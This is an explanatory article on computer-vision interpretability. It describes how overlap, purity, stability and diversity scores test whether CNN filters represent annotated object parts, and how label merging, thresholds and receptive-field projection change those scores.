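# Measuring whether neural network filters represent object parts: overlap, purity, stability and diversity

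## What it means for a filter to represent an object part

A convolutional neural network (CNN) classifies an image by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer contains filters, which are small grids of learned numbers that respond to patterns in their input. These patterns are simple in the early layers, such as edges and colours, and larger in the later ones. Researchers often describe a filter in the later layers by what seems to activate it, saying for example that one filter "detects" birds' heads and another detects wheels. These descriptions can be wrong, so researchers test them by comparing the filter's responses with images on which people have marked the parts of the objects, and express the result as a score.

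### Filters, feature maps and receptive fields

Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the basic operation. The filter slides across the input. At each position the network multiplies every weight in the filter by the input value underneath it and adds up the products, which gives one number per position. Here is a case small enough to check by hand, with dark pixels as 1 and light ones as 0:

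```
image            filter          feature map
0 0 0 1 0        -1  2 -1        0  0  6
0 0 0 1 0        -1  2 -1        0  0  4
0 0 0 1 0        -1  2 -1        2  0  2
0 0 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0
```

The image has a vertical stroke in its fourth column and one stray dark pixel near the bottom. The filter has positive weights down the middle and negative weights on either side, so it responds to vertical strokes. When the filter sits in the top right corner of the image, the stroke lies under its middle column and the sum is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. When the filter moves one step to the left, the stroke lies under a column of negative weights and the sum is −3. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU. The grid on the right shows the result.

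That grid is the filter's feature map. Each number in it is an activation, and the largest, 6, is the activation peak. The 2 in the bottom left corner comes from the stray pixel, which is not a stroke. Whether to count such weak responses matters a great deal.

Real layers work the same way on a larger scale. From the second layer on, the input is the stack of feature maps from the previous layer, and a filter has a separate grid of weights for each map. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which many of the experiments use, has 512 filters and so produces 512 feature maps for every image.

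An activation depends only on a limited patch of the image, called its theoretical receptive field. In the grid above, the patch is 3×3 pixels. A filter in the next layer combines several of those activations, so its patch is wider, and three 3×3 layers in a row give a patch of 7×7, as *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) notes. Most of the influence comes from a smaller region within the patch. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) point out that a pixel at the centre of the field can influence the output along many paths through the layers, while a pixel at the edge has very few. Influence therefore falls away from the centre roughly as a bell curve. For twenty 3×3 layers with equal weights, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide, but by their formula the curve has a standard deviation of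 under 4 pixels, so most of the influence comes from a band about 15 pixels across.

A feature map shows that a filter responded and roughly where, but it does not outline the region that triggered the response, which makes it hard to match the filter to an object part. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, describe three difficulties with using the filter's theoretical receptive field instead. In the later layers, the field is far larger than a small part such as an ear. It is also always square, while a leg is long and thin, and the part that triggers the filter may lie off-centre within it.

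### Why a few top images cannot settle the matter

An ordinary image classifier learns from labels for whole images, which don't mark parts such as heads. Even so, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that many single units (another word for filters) match human concepts, including parts, that were absent from the training labels. If most of the filters in a late layer matched parts, a person could see which parts of an animal contributed to its classification.

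This would be useful because a network can give the right answer for a bad reason. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes a network that labelled faces as wearing lipstick. When researchers masked the mouth or pasted in a different one, the lipstick score barely changed. The network was relying on other facial features, such as the eyes, that tend to occur with lipstick in photographs. Accuracy on test images would not have revealed this, but a reliable account of what each filter responds to might have.

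The obvious way to find out what a filter represents is to look at the few images that activate it most strongly and see what they have in common. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues complain that early claims of CNNs learning object parts rested largely on this kind of inspection. When they asked people to judge filters systematically, using the ten strongest images per object class, only about 7% of filters on average corresponded to a part. Among the few filters that contribute most to recognising a class, however, 40% did. The researchers plausibly suggest that this explains the earlier optimism, since anyone who looked mainly at these filters would have overestimated how many filters represent parts.

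Coherent top images are weak evidence that a particular unit is special, because random mixtures of units also have them. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compares the images that most activate a single unit with those that most activate a random direction, which is a randomly weighted mixture of all the units in a layer. Both sets looked meaningful. In the examples with handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction shared the same kind of loop or stroke, just as those for a single unit did. This does not prove that single units are meaningless.

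Looking only at a unit's top images also misses what activates it less strongly. In *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that automatically attaches verbal descriptions to units, the descriptions fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and 5% showed quite different concepts, only slightly related to the descriptions. Some of this drop is expected, because a test collection may contain few images of a given object, and colours held up better than complex concepts. But the same pattern appears with labelled images. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) counts how often images without the labelled concept still activate a neuron. For the label "building", 43.4% of such images from Google produced some activation but only 0.2% exceeded the 60% activation threshold, so how accurate the label appears depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

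A filter can also respond strongly to more than one kind of object. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) mentions a face unit that responded to both human and lion faces. If the top ten images for such a unit all happen to show human faces, they won't reveal its response to lion faces.

*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) searches combinations of up to three concepts for the best description of a neuron. Like earlier work, it still uses only the very highest activations for its main results. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) defends this simplification because it makes the analysis manageable, but argues that other activation levels should be used more. In its study of output neurons, images with intermediate activations included mislabelled examples and counterexamples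 to misleading patterns the network had learned.

### One image, one filter and four questions

Suppose a photograph measures 100 by 100 pixels, and annotators have outlined the bird's head, torso, legs and tail in it. Discarding filter A's weaker activations and projecting the rest onto the photograph gives a set of pixels called the filter mask. The pixels that the annotators assigned to the head are the head's part mask.

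| Region | Pixels in the image | Pixels in filter A's mask |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 800 | 600 |
| Torso | 2,400 | 300 |
| Legs | 300 | 0 |
| Tail | 500 | 0 |
| Background | 6,000 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Most people would say that filter A "more or less" detects heads. That answer is vague because the claim that a filter detects heads combines four separate questions.

Filter A's mask partly matches the head, covering 600 of the head's 800 pixels and 400 pixels elsewhere. The usual measure of this match is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels that both masks cover divided by the number that at least one covers. A related score, part interpretability, is the share of images in which IoU exceeds a fixed threshold.

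A filter may also respond to things other than the part it matches. Filter A does, since 300 of its pixels lie on the torso. This is separate from how well a filter matches the part. A filter that marked only a small patch around the beak would match the head badly but respond to nothing outside it. Purity scores are used to measure this, but "purity" has more than one meaning. Part purity measures how much of the response falls on one annotated part. Inconsistency measures how widely a filter's mask spreads over several annotated concepts, so a lower number is better. Activation purity does not use the annotations. It measures how much of the activation lies close to the filter's own peak, so a filter with a single sharp peak on the head in one photograph and on the tail in the next could score very well.

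Testing whether a filter finds the head in every image requires more than one image. Location instability measures how much the distance between a filter's peak and an annotated landmark, such as the centre of the head, varies from image to image. Perturbation stability is a narrower measure of whether adding noise to an image changes the assigned part. It comes from work on prototypes, which are learned vectors that a related type of network compares with patches of an image.

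Diversity scores measure the range of object parts that a layer's filters cover together, which can't be determined from one filter alone. If all 512 filters in a layer located heads perfectly, each would do well on overlap, purity and stability, but the layer would not represent legs or tails.

### Two networks built to have part filters

Researchers first used most of these scores to evaluate two networks designed to have filters that represent parts. Both networks learn without part annotations.

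According to *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017), a filter in a late layer of an ordinary CNN often mixes patterns, and may respond to both the head and the leg of a cat. The paper's interpretable CNN adds an extra penalty, or loss, for each filter in the last layers during training. The loss compares the filter's feature map with a set of templates. Each position in the map has a template whose values are highest there and fall with distance, turning negative at about a quarter of the map's width by default. One further template is negative everywhere and represents images without the part. The loss is lower when the mutual information between feature maps and templates is higher, so each map should fit one template clearly and the others poorly. The aim is for each filter to respond to only one category of object, with a single peak on images of that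 category.

The network also contains a mask layer. For each image, it finds the filter's peak, multiplies the feature map by the template centred there and sets negative values to zero. This removes weak responses far from the peak. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) stress in a longer account of the network, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, that the mask layer is separate from the loss, so one can train a network with the mask but without the loss to see what the loss contributes. The mask also produces some of the tidiness that part interpretability records, because that score uses feature maps from after the masking. Activation purity uses the maps from before it.

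This design does not require a filter to match a part that has a name. According to the 2019 paper, a filter may come to represent half of a head, or the region where the torso joins the tail. The paper also assumes that each image contains a single target object and that different categories do not share parts. These assumptions suit cropped photographs of animals better than street scenes. Zhang and colleagues still regard the choice of a metric for filters as an open problem.

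Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) object in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* that these filters can only represent parts in "ball-like areas". This is expected, because each template describes one compact blob of activation. Their compositional CNN drops the templates and sorts the filters of a layer into groups, using five groups in networks that classify a single animal category. A loss encourages feature maps in the same group to be similar across the training images and discourages similarity between groups. Training alternates between adjusting the network's weights and regrouping the filters. The loss does not prescribe a shape, so a group can represent a wing or a region with no definite outline, such as the sky behind the bird.

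Shen and colleagues thought the existing scores were too closely tied to compact parts, so they devised inconsistency and diversity to evaluate their own network, the compositional CNN. These two scores closely match what the loss encourages, which is agreement within a group of filters and difference between groups, so it would be surprising if the network did badly on them. The scores are not circular, though, because the loss only compares filters with one another, and a group of filters could agree perfectly on a patch that no person would recognise as a part. Inconsistency compares the filters with outlines that people drew, so its value depends on which parts those people chose to outline.

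## The annotated parts that filters are compared with

Researchers annotate an object part by outlining it pixel by pixel to make a part mask, drawing a box around it, or marking its centre with a point. Masks can be used to calculate the most scores, but they take the most work to make. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* that 50 annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining the parts in some 91,000 photographs.

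### Masks, boxes and points

Zhang and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues all compared filters with PASCAL-Part, a set of part masks for photographs of animals, people, vehicles and other objects. *Detect What You Can* (2014) introduced the set and describes masks for the body parts of six animal categories, which most filter studies use. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) combined PASCAL-Part with four other collections to make Broden, which also has labels for whole objects, materials and colours. *PartImageNet* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2021) outlined parts in about 24,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images.

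| Dataset | Annotation | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | Masks | 193 kinds of part in 20 object classes |
| Broden | Masks | 234 kinds of part, along with other concepts |
| Helen | Masks | Facial features and hair |
| PartImageNet | Masks | Two to five parts for each of 11 broad categories, from birds to bottles |
| ILSVRC Animal-Part | Boxes | Heads and legs of 30 kinds of animal |
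| CUB-200-2011 | Points | 15 landmarks on birds of 200 species |
| FunnyBirds | Exact masks | Five parts on birds of 50 invented species |

IoU and inconsistency both count pixels, so they need masks. A researcher can reduce a mask to a box or a centre point, but can't recover an outline from either. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, for example, fitted a box around each PASCAL-Part mask and tested filters against the boxes. This comparison is coarser because a box around a slanting leg also contains a lot of background.

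Location instability needs only the positions of landmarks, so it can be computed from any of the three kinds of annotation. Zhang and colleagues computed it with the head and front legs from the ILSVRC boxes, and with the head, back and tail from the CUB points. Points can also be used to measure a form of part purity, which is the share of a prototype's most strongly activating image patches that contain the same landmark. Neither activation purity nor Shen and colleagues' diversity score needs part annotations.

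Recent work still divides the scores this way. To evaluate *DisParQ*, a method that learns part concepts without labels, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) measured overlap and purity with PartImageNet's masks, and a different purity score with CUB's points. ProtoQuant, a rival method, had the highest purity of the label-free methods on PartImageNet, at 82.1%, but only 24.6% on CUB, where DisParQ reached 54.5%. The annotations alone can't explain this difference, because the formulas differ and the researchers trained separate models for each dataset. Purity figures are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and formula.

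The images in *FunnyBirds* (2023) are computer-generated, so the exact pixels of each beak, wing, foot, eye and tail are available without hand-drawn outlines. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) used these masks to automatically find prototypes that mix parts. They scored the prototypes by pattern purity, which falls as a prototype's strongest patches show more combinations of parts. For real photographs, they considered it subjective whether a prototype mixes parts, so they asked people. The five named parts do not include the neck or the torso, so a filter that responds to either has no mask to be compared with. A method that works on these simple artificial birds may also fail on real ones.

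### How merging parts changes a filter's label

PASCAL-Part has separate labels for a bird's beak, neck, left eye and right eye. Researchers usually merge such labels into larger parts before scoring filters, and they don't all merge them in the same way.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues used four parts for birds: the head (including the beak and eyes), the torso (including the neck and wings), the legs, and the tail. Shen and colleagues merged labels to obtain stable concepts and cite an earlier paper by Zhang and colleagues as their model, but they group the neck with the head and add the background as a fifth concept.

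The bird photograph from the previous section shows what difference this makes. Suppose that 400 of the torso's 2,400 pixels are neck, so the earlier table followed Zhang and colleagues' rule. Filter B, which fires mainly on the neck, has a mask of 500 pixels: 300 on the neck, 100 on the rest of the head, 50 on the rest of the torso and 50 on the background.

| | Neck counted as torso | Neck counted as head |
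|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the head | 800 | 1,200 |
| Pixels in the torso | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Filter B's pixels on the head | 100 | 400 |
| Filter B's pixels on the torso | 350 | 50 |
| IoU with the head | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| IoU with the torso | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Inconsistency | 0.80 | 0.64 |

When the neck belongs to the head, filter B and the head share 400 pixels and together cover 500 + 1,200 − 400 = 1,300, so the IoU is 400/1,300, or 0.31. Inconsistency is the entropy, −Σ *P* log *P*, where *P* is the share of the filter's mask that falls on each concept. The shares are 0.8 for the head and 0.1 each for the torso and background, which gives 0.64 with natural logarithms. Both columns treat the background as a concept, so they differ only in which part the neck belongs to.

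Part interpretability requires an IoU above 0.2, so filter B matches no part under the first rule but matches the head under the second. If every test image looked like this one, switching from the first rule to the second would raise the filter's part interpretability from 0 to 1. Even a filter that covered exactly the neck would fail under Zhang and colleagues' rule, because its IoU would be only 400/2,400, or about 0.17.

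Neck filters are common enough that it matters whether the neck is grouped with the torso or the head. When Zhang and colleagues named the filters of an interpretable CNN for birds by hand, they assigned 36.5% to the torso, 21.2% to the neck, 19.2% to the head and 11.5% to the wings. Under their own merging rule, which adds the neck and wings to the torso, the torso would account for 69.2% of the filters and the head for 19.2%. Under Shen and colleagues' rule, which adds the wings to the torso but the neck to the head, the torso would account for 48.0% and the head for 40.4%.

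Adding the background as a concept changes some filters' scores even more. A filter that marks only the sky matches none of Zhang and colleagues' four parts, so its part interpretability is 0. But its whole mask falls on the background concept, so its inconsistency is 0, the best possible score. This is reasonable for the compositional CNN, which is meant to represent such regions, but low inconsistency is therefore not evidence that a filter represents an object part.

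Other merges affect the scores similarly. For cats, Zhang and colleagues treat the front legs, back legs and tail as separate parts, while Shen and colleagues treat all the legs as one concept and join the tail to the torso. On the Helen photographs, Shen and colleagues use only three concepts (face, hair and background), so filters for eyes and filters for lips both count as face filters. Their concepts are coarsest for networks that classify several animals, where each whole animal is one concept and its background another. Inconsistency then can't distinguish a filter for cats' heads from one that responds to both heads and tails. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) describes a grouping of the 15 CUB landmarks into seven regions.

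A researcher who disagrees with how PASCAL-Part labels were merged can go back to the original labels and merge them differently. This isn't possible for a bird's neck in PartImageNet, because the only bird labels are head, body, wing, foot and tail, and annotators had to decide where the neck belonged as they drew. He et al. admit that no set of rules could make all annotators draw the boundary between head and body in the same place. They reduced this inconsistency by giving each broad category to one group of annotators, but some presumably remains in the masks.

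### Unnamed, missing and nested parts

When a filter follows an unnamed region, such as half a head or the join between torso and tail, researchers can only compare its mask with the named parts nearby. In the bird photograph, a filter that covers exactly half of the head has an IoU of 0.5 with the head. A filter that covers 200 pixels of the torso and an adjoining 200 of the tail has an IoU of 0.29 with the tail, so it counts as a tail filter under part interpretability. Although this filter always marks the same spot, its inconsistency is 0.69, the same as for a filter that fires on the head in half of the images and on the legs in the other half.

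Such filters occur in practice. In the human judgements that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues collected, about 10% of filters responded systematically to something other than a single part, including pieces of parts and several parts together. Zhang and colleagues used the label "hip & tail" for 5.8% of their bird filters.

A different problem arises when a part has a name but nobody has labelled it. Zhou and colleagues warn that a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however clear the concept is to a person. PASCAL-Part, for example, has no label for car door handles. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compared filters with the annotated boxes and found filters, or combinations of filters, that detected 34 of 105 parts reasonably well. Human judges found more parts, including several that PASCAL-Part does not label.

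Researchers remove some annotated parts when they prepare the data. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed very small parts, such as eyebrows, and parts with ten or fewer examples, such as bicycle headlights. *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts* (2017) describes a similar rule for rare parts. Other parts were never outlined. Where two parts overlap heavily, Li and colleagues label only the larger one, so they label a guitar's fingerboard but not its strings. A filter that responded to the strings would look like an imprecise fingerboard filter.

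It is also unclear whether to count left and right parts separately. Zhou and colleagues ignore such distinctions, and Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues treat a car's wheels as a single kind of part. Suppose the bird's 300 leg pixels are divided equally between its two legs. A filter that marks both legs perfectly has an IoU of 1 with a single "legs" label, but only 0.5 with either leg if they have separate labels. A filter that marks only the left leg has an IoU of 0.5 with the single label and 1 with a separate left-leg label, so either way of counting lowers one filter's score.

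Nested parts, such as an eye within a head, also complicate the comparison. If the eye counts only as part of an 800-pixel head, a filter that perfectly marks a 20-pixel eye has an IoU of 20/800, or 0.025, and matches nothing. In Broden, a pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". This works for IoU, which compares the filter with each concept separately, but not for inconsistency, because the entropy formula needs shares that add up to 1 and these would add up to more. Li and colleagues' dataset records which parts lie inside others, with 317 such relations in 201 object classes, so a researcher can choose which level to use.

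The number of parts in a dataset depends on how they are counted. Pardyl and colleagues count 40 part classes in PartImageNet, with all four-legged animals sharing one "head" label. Li and colleagues count 609 in the same dataset, which is roughly the total if every object class has its own part labels. The choice affects any diversity score that counts distinct concepts.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem of unnamed parts and point to two responses. One is to accept loose matches, which is why the usual IoU cut-offs are as low as 0.2 or 0.04. The filters on half of the head and on the join between torso and tail pass a cut-off of 0.2. A perfect neck or eye filter still fails, because it covers only a small fraction of the labelled part. A loose match can also give a filter a misleading name, as when the filter on the join is labelled a tail filter.

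The other response is to use landmarks. A filter that always responds to the same half of the head should stay at a fairly steady distance from the head's centre, so it can have low location instability even though its region has no name or outline. This also helps with parts that nobody has labelled. However, the score doesn't show which part the filter responds to, so someone still has to look at the images to identify it.

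### Part labels from segmentation models

Because drawing masks by hand takes so much work, researchers now sometimes use segmentation models to label parts. Li and colleagues trained such a model on their hand-drawn masks and used it to label the remaining images in ImageNet's training set, which has about 1.3 million in total. They used the results to train a more robust image classifier, not to score filters, and drew all the masks in their own dataset by hand to avoid bias from other models. They also tested two existing models, VLPart, which finds parts from their names, and SAM, which outlines a region that the user indicates. Without training on the new masks, both failed to divide objects into correctly named parts in the paper's example images, though these are too few to establish an error rate.

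*Weakly-Supervised Affordance Grounding Guided by Part-Level Semantic Priors* (2025) describes a method that uses VLPart to draw a box around a part and SAM to outline the part within the box. When the researchers asked for the part involved in an action, VLPart usually drew a box around the whole object, though asking for the part by name usually gave better results. An error of this kind could make a good filter fail the comparison. If a model labelled the whole 4,000-pixel bird as its head, a filter that marked the real 800-pixel head perfectly would have an IoU of exactly 0.2 and would not pass Zhang and colleagues' cut-off.

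A model can also draw an accurate outline around something that doesn't match the description it was given. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) introduces a test with 2,146 edited images, each with a correct description of the target and a misleading one. The edits changed the target's surface, material or surroundings but not its outline. Recent models, including SAM 3, often produced accurate masks in response to the misleading description. This is worse for scoring filters than a ragged outline, because a filter could get credit for detecting a part that isn't there. The images were designed to mislead, so such errors are probably less common in ordinary photographs.

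Models trained on hand-drawn part masks make mistakes too. He et al. found that models trained on PartImageNet drew inaccurate boundaries between parts, confused similar parts and missed small ones. Filter scores are sensitive to all of these errors, as the neck and eye examples show. None of these experiments measured how much the errors would change a filter's score. A simple, direct test would be to score the same filters on the same images with hand-drawn masks and then with the model's masks.

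## How a filter's activations are turned into an image mask

Before researchers can compare a filter with an annotated part, they have to convert its coarse feature map into a filter mask. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set out a procedure that both Zhang and colleagues and Shen and colleagues later adapted:

1. Run every image in a dataset through the network and record the filter's activation at every position of every feature map.
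2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. Each filter gets its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest cells.
4. Include a pixel in the mask if its enlarged value is at least the threshold.

Shen and colleagues also project the activations onto the image before applying a threshold, but they choose the threshold differently. Zhang and colleagues apply the threshold to the coarse grid first and then mark a region of the image around each cell that passes. These choices can greatly change a filter's score.

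### How coarse the masks are

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces a 14 by 14 feature map, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 in total. Suppose a bird's head fills a square of 40 by 40 pixels within a block of three by three cells, and a filter fires in exactly those nine cells. The mask measures 48 by 48 pixels, so its IoU with the head is 1,600/2,304, or 0.69, even though the filter fired in the right cells. If a filter fires only in the single cell that contains an eye of 7 by 7 pixels, the IoU is 49/256, or 0.19, just below Zhang and colleagues' cut-off.

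Bilinear interpolation gives the mask a smoother edge, but it adds no information about where the part ends. If a single active cell is surrounded by zeros and its activation is twice the threshold, the enlarged values fall to the threshold 8 pixels from the cell's centre along the row, and the mask contains about 157 pixels. If the activation is ten times the threshold, the mask contains about 686 pixels, even though the part in the photograph could be the same size in both cases.

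Smooth mask edges can also mislead viewers. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) warn in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that interpolated heat maps lead non-experts to believe the maps estimate the importance of each pixel.

### What a fixed quantile does to rare and common parts

Each filter has its own threshold, which keeps the top 0.5% of its activations. This makes filters comparable even if one's activations are typically a hundred times larger than another's. On a 14 by 14 map, the threshold keeps an average of about one of the 196 cells per image.

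However, the rule fixes how many cells each filter keeps, regardless of how often the part appears. Suppose the dataset has 1,000 photographs of birds. Each filter then has 196,000 cells and keeps 980 of them. The table shows three filters that all respond most strongly to the correct part. It counts whole cells and ignores the effects of enlargement.

| What the filter detects | Cells showing the part | Cells kept | Share of kept cells on the part | Share of the part's cells kept |
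|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crest, visible in 20 photographs | 200 | 980 | 20% | 100% |
| A raised wing, visible in 98 photographs | 980 | 980 | 100% | 100% |
| The head, visible in every photograph | 16,000 | 980 | 100% | 6% |

The crest filter fires rarely, so the threshold drops until 780 weaker responses to other things fill its quota. These responses make the filter look impure even if they are tiny. The head filter fires often, so the threshold removes 94% of its correct responses and its mask covers only a small part of the heads. Only the wing filter is measured fairly, because its part happens to occupy 0.5% of the cells. Adding more photographs of crested birds would improve the crest filter's score without any change to the network.

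The rule fails for a filter whose activations are zero almost everywhere. After ReLU, a filter may have positive activations in only 0.1% of cells, so no positive threshold can keep 0.5% of cells. If the threshold is set to zero, every pixel is at or above it, and the mask covers the whole image.

Shen and colleagues instead vary a threshold, τ, and report inconsistency and diversity at each value, which avoids relying on one arbitrary threshold. They choose values of τ that spread the diversity scores evenly between 0 and 1. Since diversity describes a whole layer, τ appears to be the same for all its filters, which brings back the problem of scale. At a high τ, a filter with generally small activations has an empty mask, and its inconsistency is undefined because the formula divides by the size of the mask.

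A third approach is to tune the threshold. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which compares many ways of scoring descriptions of neurons, keeps the top fraction α of activations. It usually chooses α separately for each score, using the value that performs best on a small set of held-out neurons. Each score then has a threshold that suits it, but two scores for the same neuron may be computed from different sets of activations.

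### From a cell to a region of the image

Bilinear enlargement treats a feature map as a low-resolution map of the image. Zhou and colleagues place each cell's value at the centre of its receptive field, so their method uses the field's position but not its size. The alternative is to mark the whole receptive field, which requires estimating its size.

The theoretical receptive field can be calculated from the network's design by working backwards from one cell. A region *w* cells wide depends on a region (*w* − 1) × stride + kernel size cells wide in the previous layer, where the stride is how far the filter moves at each step and the kernel size is its width. In VGG-16, the last three 3×3 layers widen one cell to 7, and the pooling layer before them, which halves the map's resolution, widens this to 14. Repeating the calculation back to the image gives a field 196 pixels wide, so a single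 active cell would mark most of the photograph. In many of the prototype networks that Carmichael and colleagues examined, the field at the layer in question covers the entire image.

Researchers can also measure a unit's receptive field by experiment. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) took the images that most strongly activated a unit and covered an 11-by-11-pixel patch with random values, moving the patch 3 pixels at a time. This gave about 5,000 altered copies of each image. They recorded how much the activation changed at each patch position, centred the resulting maps on the unit's peak and averaged them. In the last layer they tested, the theoretical field was 195 pixels wide, but the measured fields averaged 70 to 72 pixels.

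Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector*, adapted this method to VGG-16 in an object detection network and measured an average width of about 104 pixels for the last convolutional layer. The table compares the regions that one active cell in this layer would mark in a 224 by 224 image, assuming its neighbours are zero and its field lies fully inside the image.

| Method | Width of the region | Share of the image |
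|---|---|---|
| Bilinear enlargement | Under 32 pixels | At most 2% |
| Measured receptive field | About 104 pixels | 22% |
| Theoretical receptive field | 196 pixels | 77% |

Carmichael and colleagues tested how much the projection method matters for prototypes. They kept each network the same and fixed the marked region at 72 by 72 pixels, so only its position could differ. They then counted the prototypes whose region contained the same annotated part in at least 80% of the relevant images. For one version of VGG-16, 69.5% of prototypes passed when exact theoretical receptive fields set the region's position, but only 44.1% passed when the researchers enlarged the map directly. Receptive fields scored higher in eight of the ten networks, the two methods tied in one, and direct enlargement scored higher in a version of ResNet-50, by 53.5% to 47.9%. The projection method can therefore affect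 the score as much as a real difference between networks, though these results may not carry over to filters.

### Why the scale is only approximate

For their overlap comparison, Zhang and colleagues drew a round region for each activation above the threshold and combined the regions into a mask, rather than using any of these methods unchanged. For pictures of what the interpretable CNN's filters respond to, they used the 2014 occlusion method. That method averages aligned maps from several images, so it works poorly for a filter in an ordinary CNN that has no consistent shape to align. To keep the comparison fair, they used round regions for both kinds of network.

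Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even the best methods give only "an approximate scale" for the receptive field. One reason is that the field fades out gradually. Xiang and colleagues set its edge by counting only the pixels where covering the image changed the activation by at least the average amount. A stricter rule would have given a smaller field. They also estimated the width from Luo and colleagues' theory, which gave about 95 pixels instead of 104. Field size also varies between units. The 2014 measurements had a spread of about 20 pixels around the average of 70 to 72, so a single size would be clearly wrong for many units.

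An error in width has a larger effect on area, because area grows with the square of the width. Suppose a bird's head is a disc 72 pixels wide and a filter's peak falls exactly at the head's centre. Suppose also that the filter's mask is a single round region, as it often is when the threshold leaves about one cell per image.

| Assumed width of the region | IoU with the head | Share of the mask on the head |
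|---|---|---|
| 36 pixels | 0.25 | 100% |
| 72 pixels | 1.00 | 100% |
| 104 pixels | 0.48 | 48% |
| 196 pixels | 0.13 | 13% |

The filter and the photograph are the same in every row. At the smallest width, the filter seems to detect a fragment of the head, and at the largest it fails to match the head at all. This error affects any score that counts pixels. A region that is too wide also covers the neck and background, which makes the filter look less pure. It also makes the layer look more diverse, because the layer's masks cover more of the image. Shen and colleagues take their projection method from Zhang and colleagues, so their scores have the same problem. The region's size doesn't affect location instability, which uses only the centre.

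Using the same regions for every network removes one source of unfairness, but a region 104 pixels wide still favors filters that detect parts of about that size. If one network's filters mostly detect heads and another's mostly detect eyes, the first network could get better overlap scores even if the second network's filters are just as reliable.

### What the weaker activations contain

Zhang and colleagues criticise Network Dissection for analysing only the strongest 0.5% of activations, because they want most of a filter's activations to have a clear meaning. But they use the same threshold to measure part interpretability. A filter could therefore score well for its strongest activations even if its weaker ones fall on unrelated parts.

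In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) used a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and made a separate mask for each. They then searched for the combination of three concepts, such as "street OR building OR sky", that best matched each mask. The IoU figures below are averages for the last layer of ResNet-18, which uses ReLU. The last column shows how often the best description was generic, such as "black OR blue OR grey", in a random sample of 128 units.

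| Activation range | Average IoU | Generic descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The weakest activations score highest on IoU because they cover large areas, as do common colours, so the two overlap well even if the unit has learned nothing about colour. La Rosa and colleagues found the same generic descriptions in untrained networks, whose activations are essentially random. This is a good reason to discard the lowest range, but not the middle ranges, which nearly always had more specific descriptions.

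Some of these middle activations mark the same concept as the strongest ones. One unit responded to streets at every activation level, but in more specific settings as its activation rose. La Rosa and colleagues also noticed that weaker activations often surround the object that the strongest ones mark. Lowering the threshold for a head filter might therefore add a ring of neck and background to the mask.

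In other units, the ranges had little in common. One unit's descriptions included a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues inspected the 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere across the five ranges. An earlier study had put the figure at 31% for the highest activations alone. The researchers caution that these judgements are subjective, and the generic descriptions in the lowest ranges may account for part of the increase. Even so, a filter that looks pure above the usual threshold may also respond to unrelated concepts below it.

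The network seems to use weaker activations too, so leaving them out of the mask matters. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports an experiment that removed activations from one range at a time. Removing lower ranges changed predictions about as much as removing the narrow top range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that, in language models, suppressing a neuron only within the range linked to a concept impaired the model on that concept about as much as suppressing the neuron completely, and impaired it less on other concepts.

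Another option is to use the activation values themselves instead of a binary mask. Suppose a filter has an activation of 5 in each of ten head cells and 1 in each of ten torso cells. The head makes up half of a binary mask if the threshold is below 1, and all of it if the threshold is 2. Adding up the activations gives the head 50 out of 60, or 83%, without a threshold. Activation purity also adds up activation values. However, many weak responses can outweigh a few strong ones. With a hundred torso cells instead of ten, the head's share would fall to 33%.

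La Rosa and colleagues combine the two approaches in a score called label masking. They hide everything in the image except the concept in the unit's description, then measure how similar the activations are to those for the full image. The score uses the actual activation values, but only within one range, so it still depends on where the ranges begin and end. Most descriptions for the lowest range were generic, yet its score averaged 0.64, compared with 0.58 for the highest range, so using continuous values is not enough to separate meaningful responses from generic ones.

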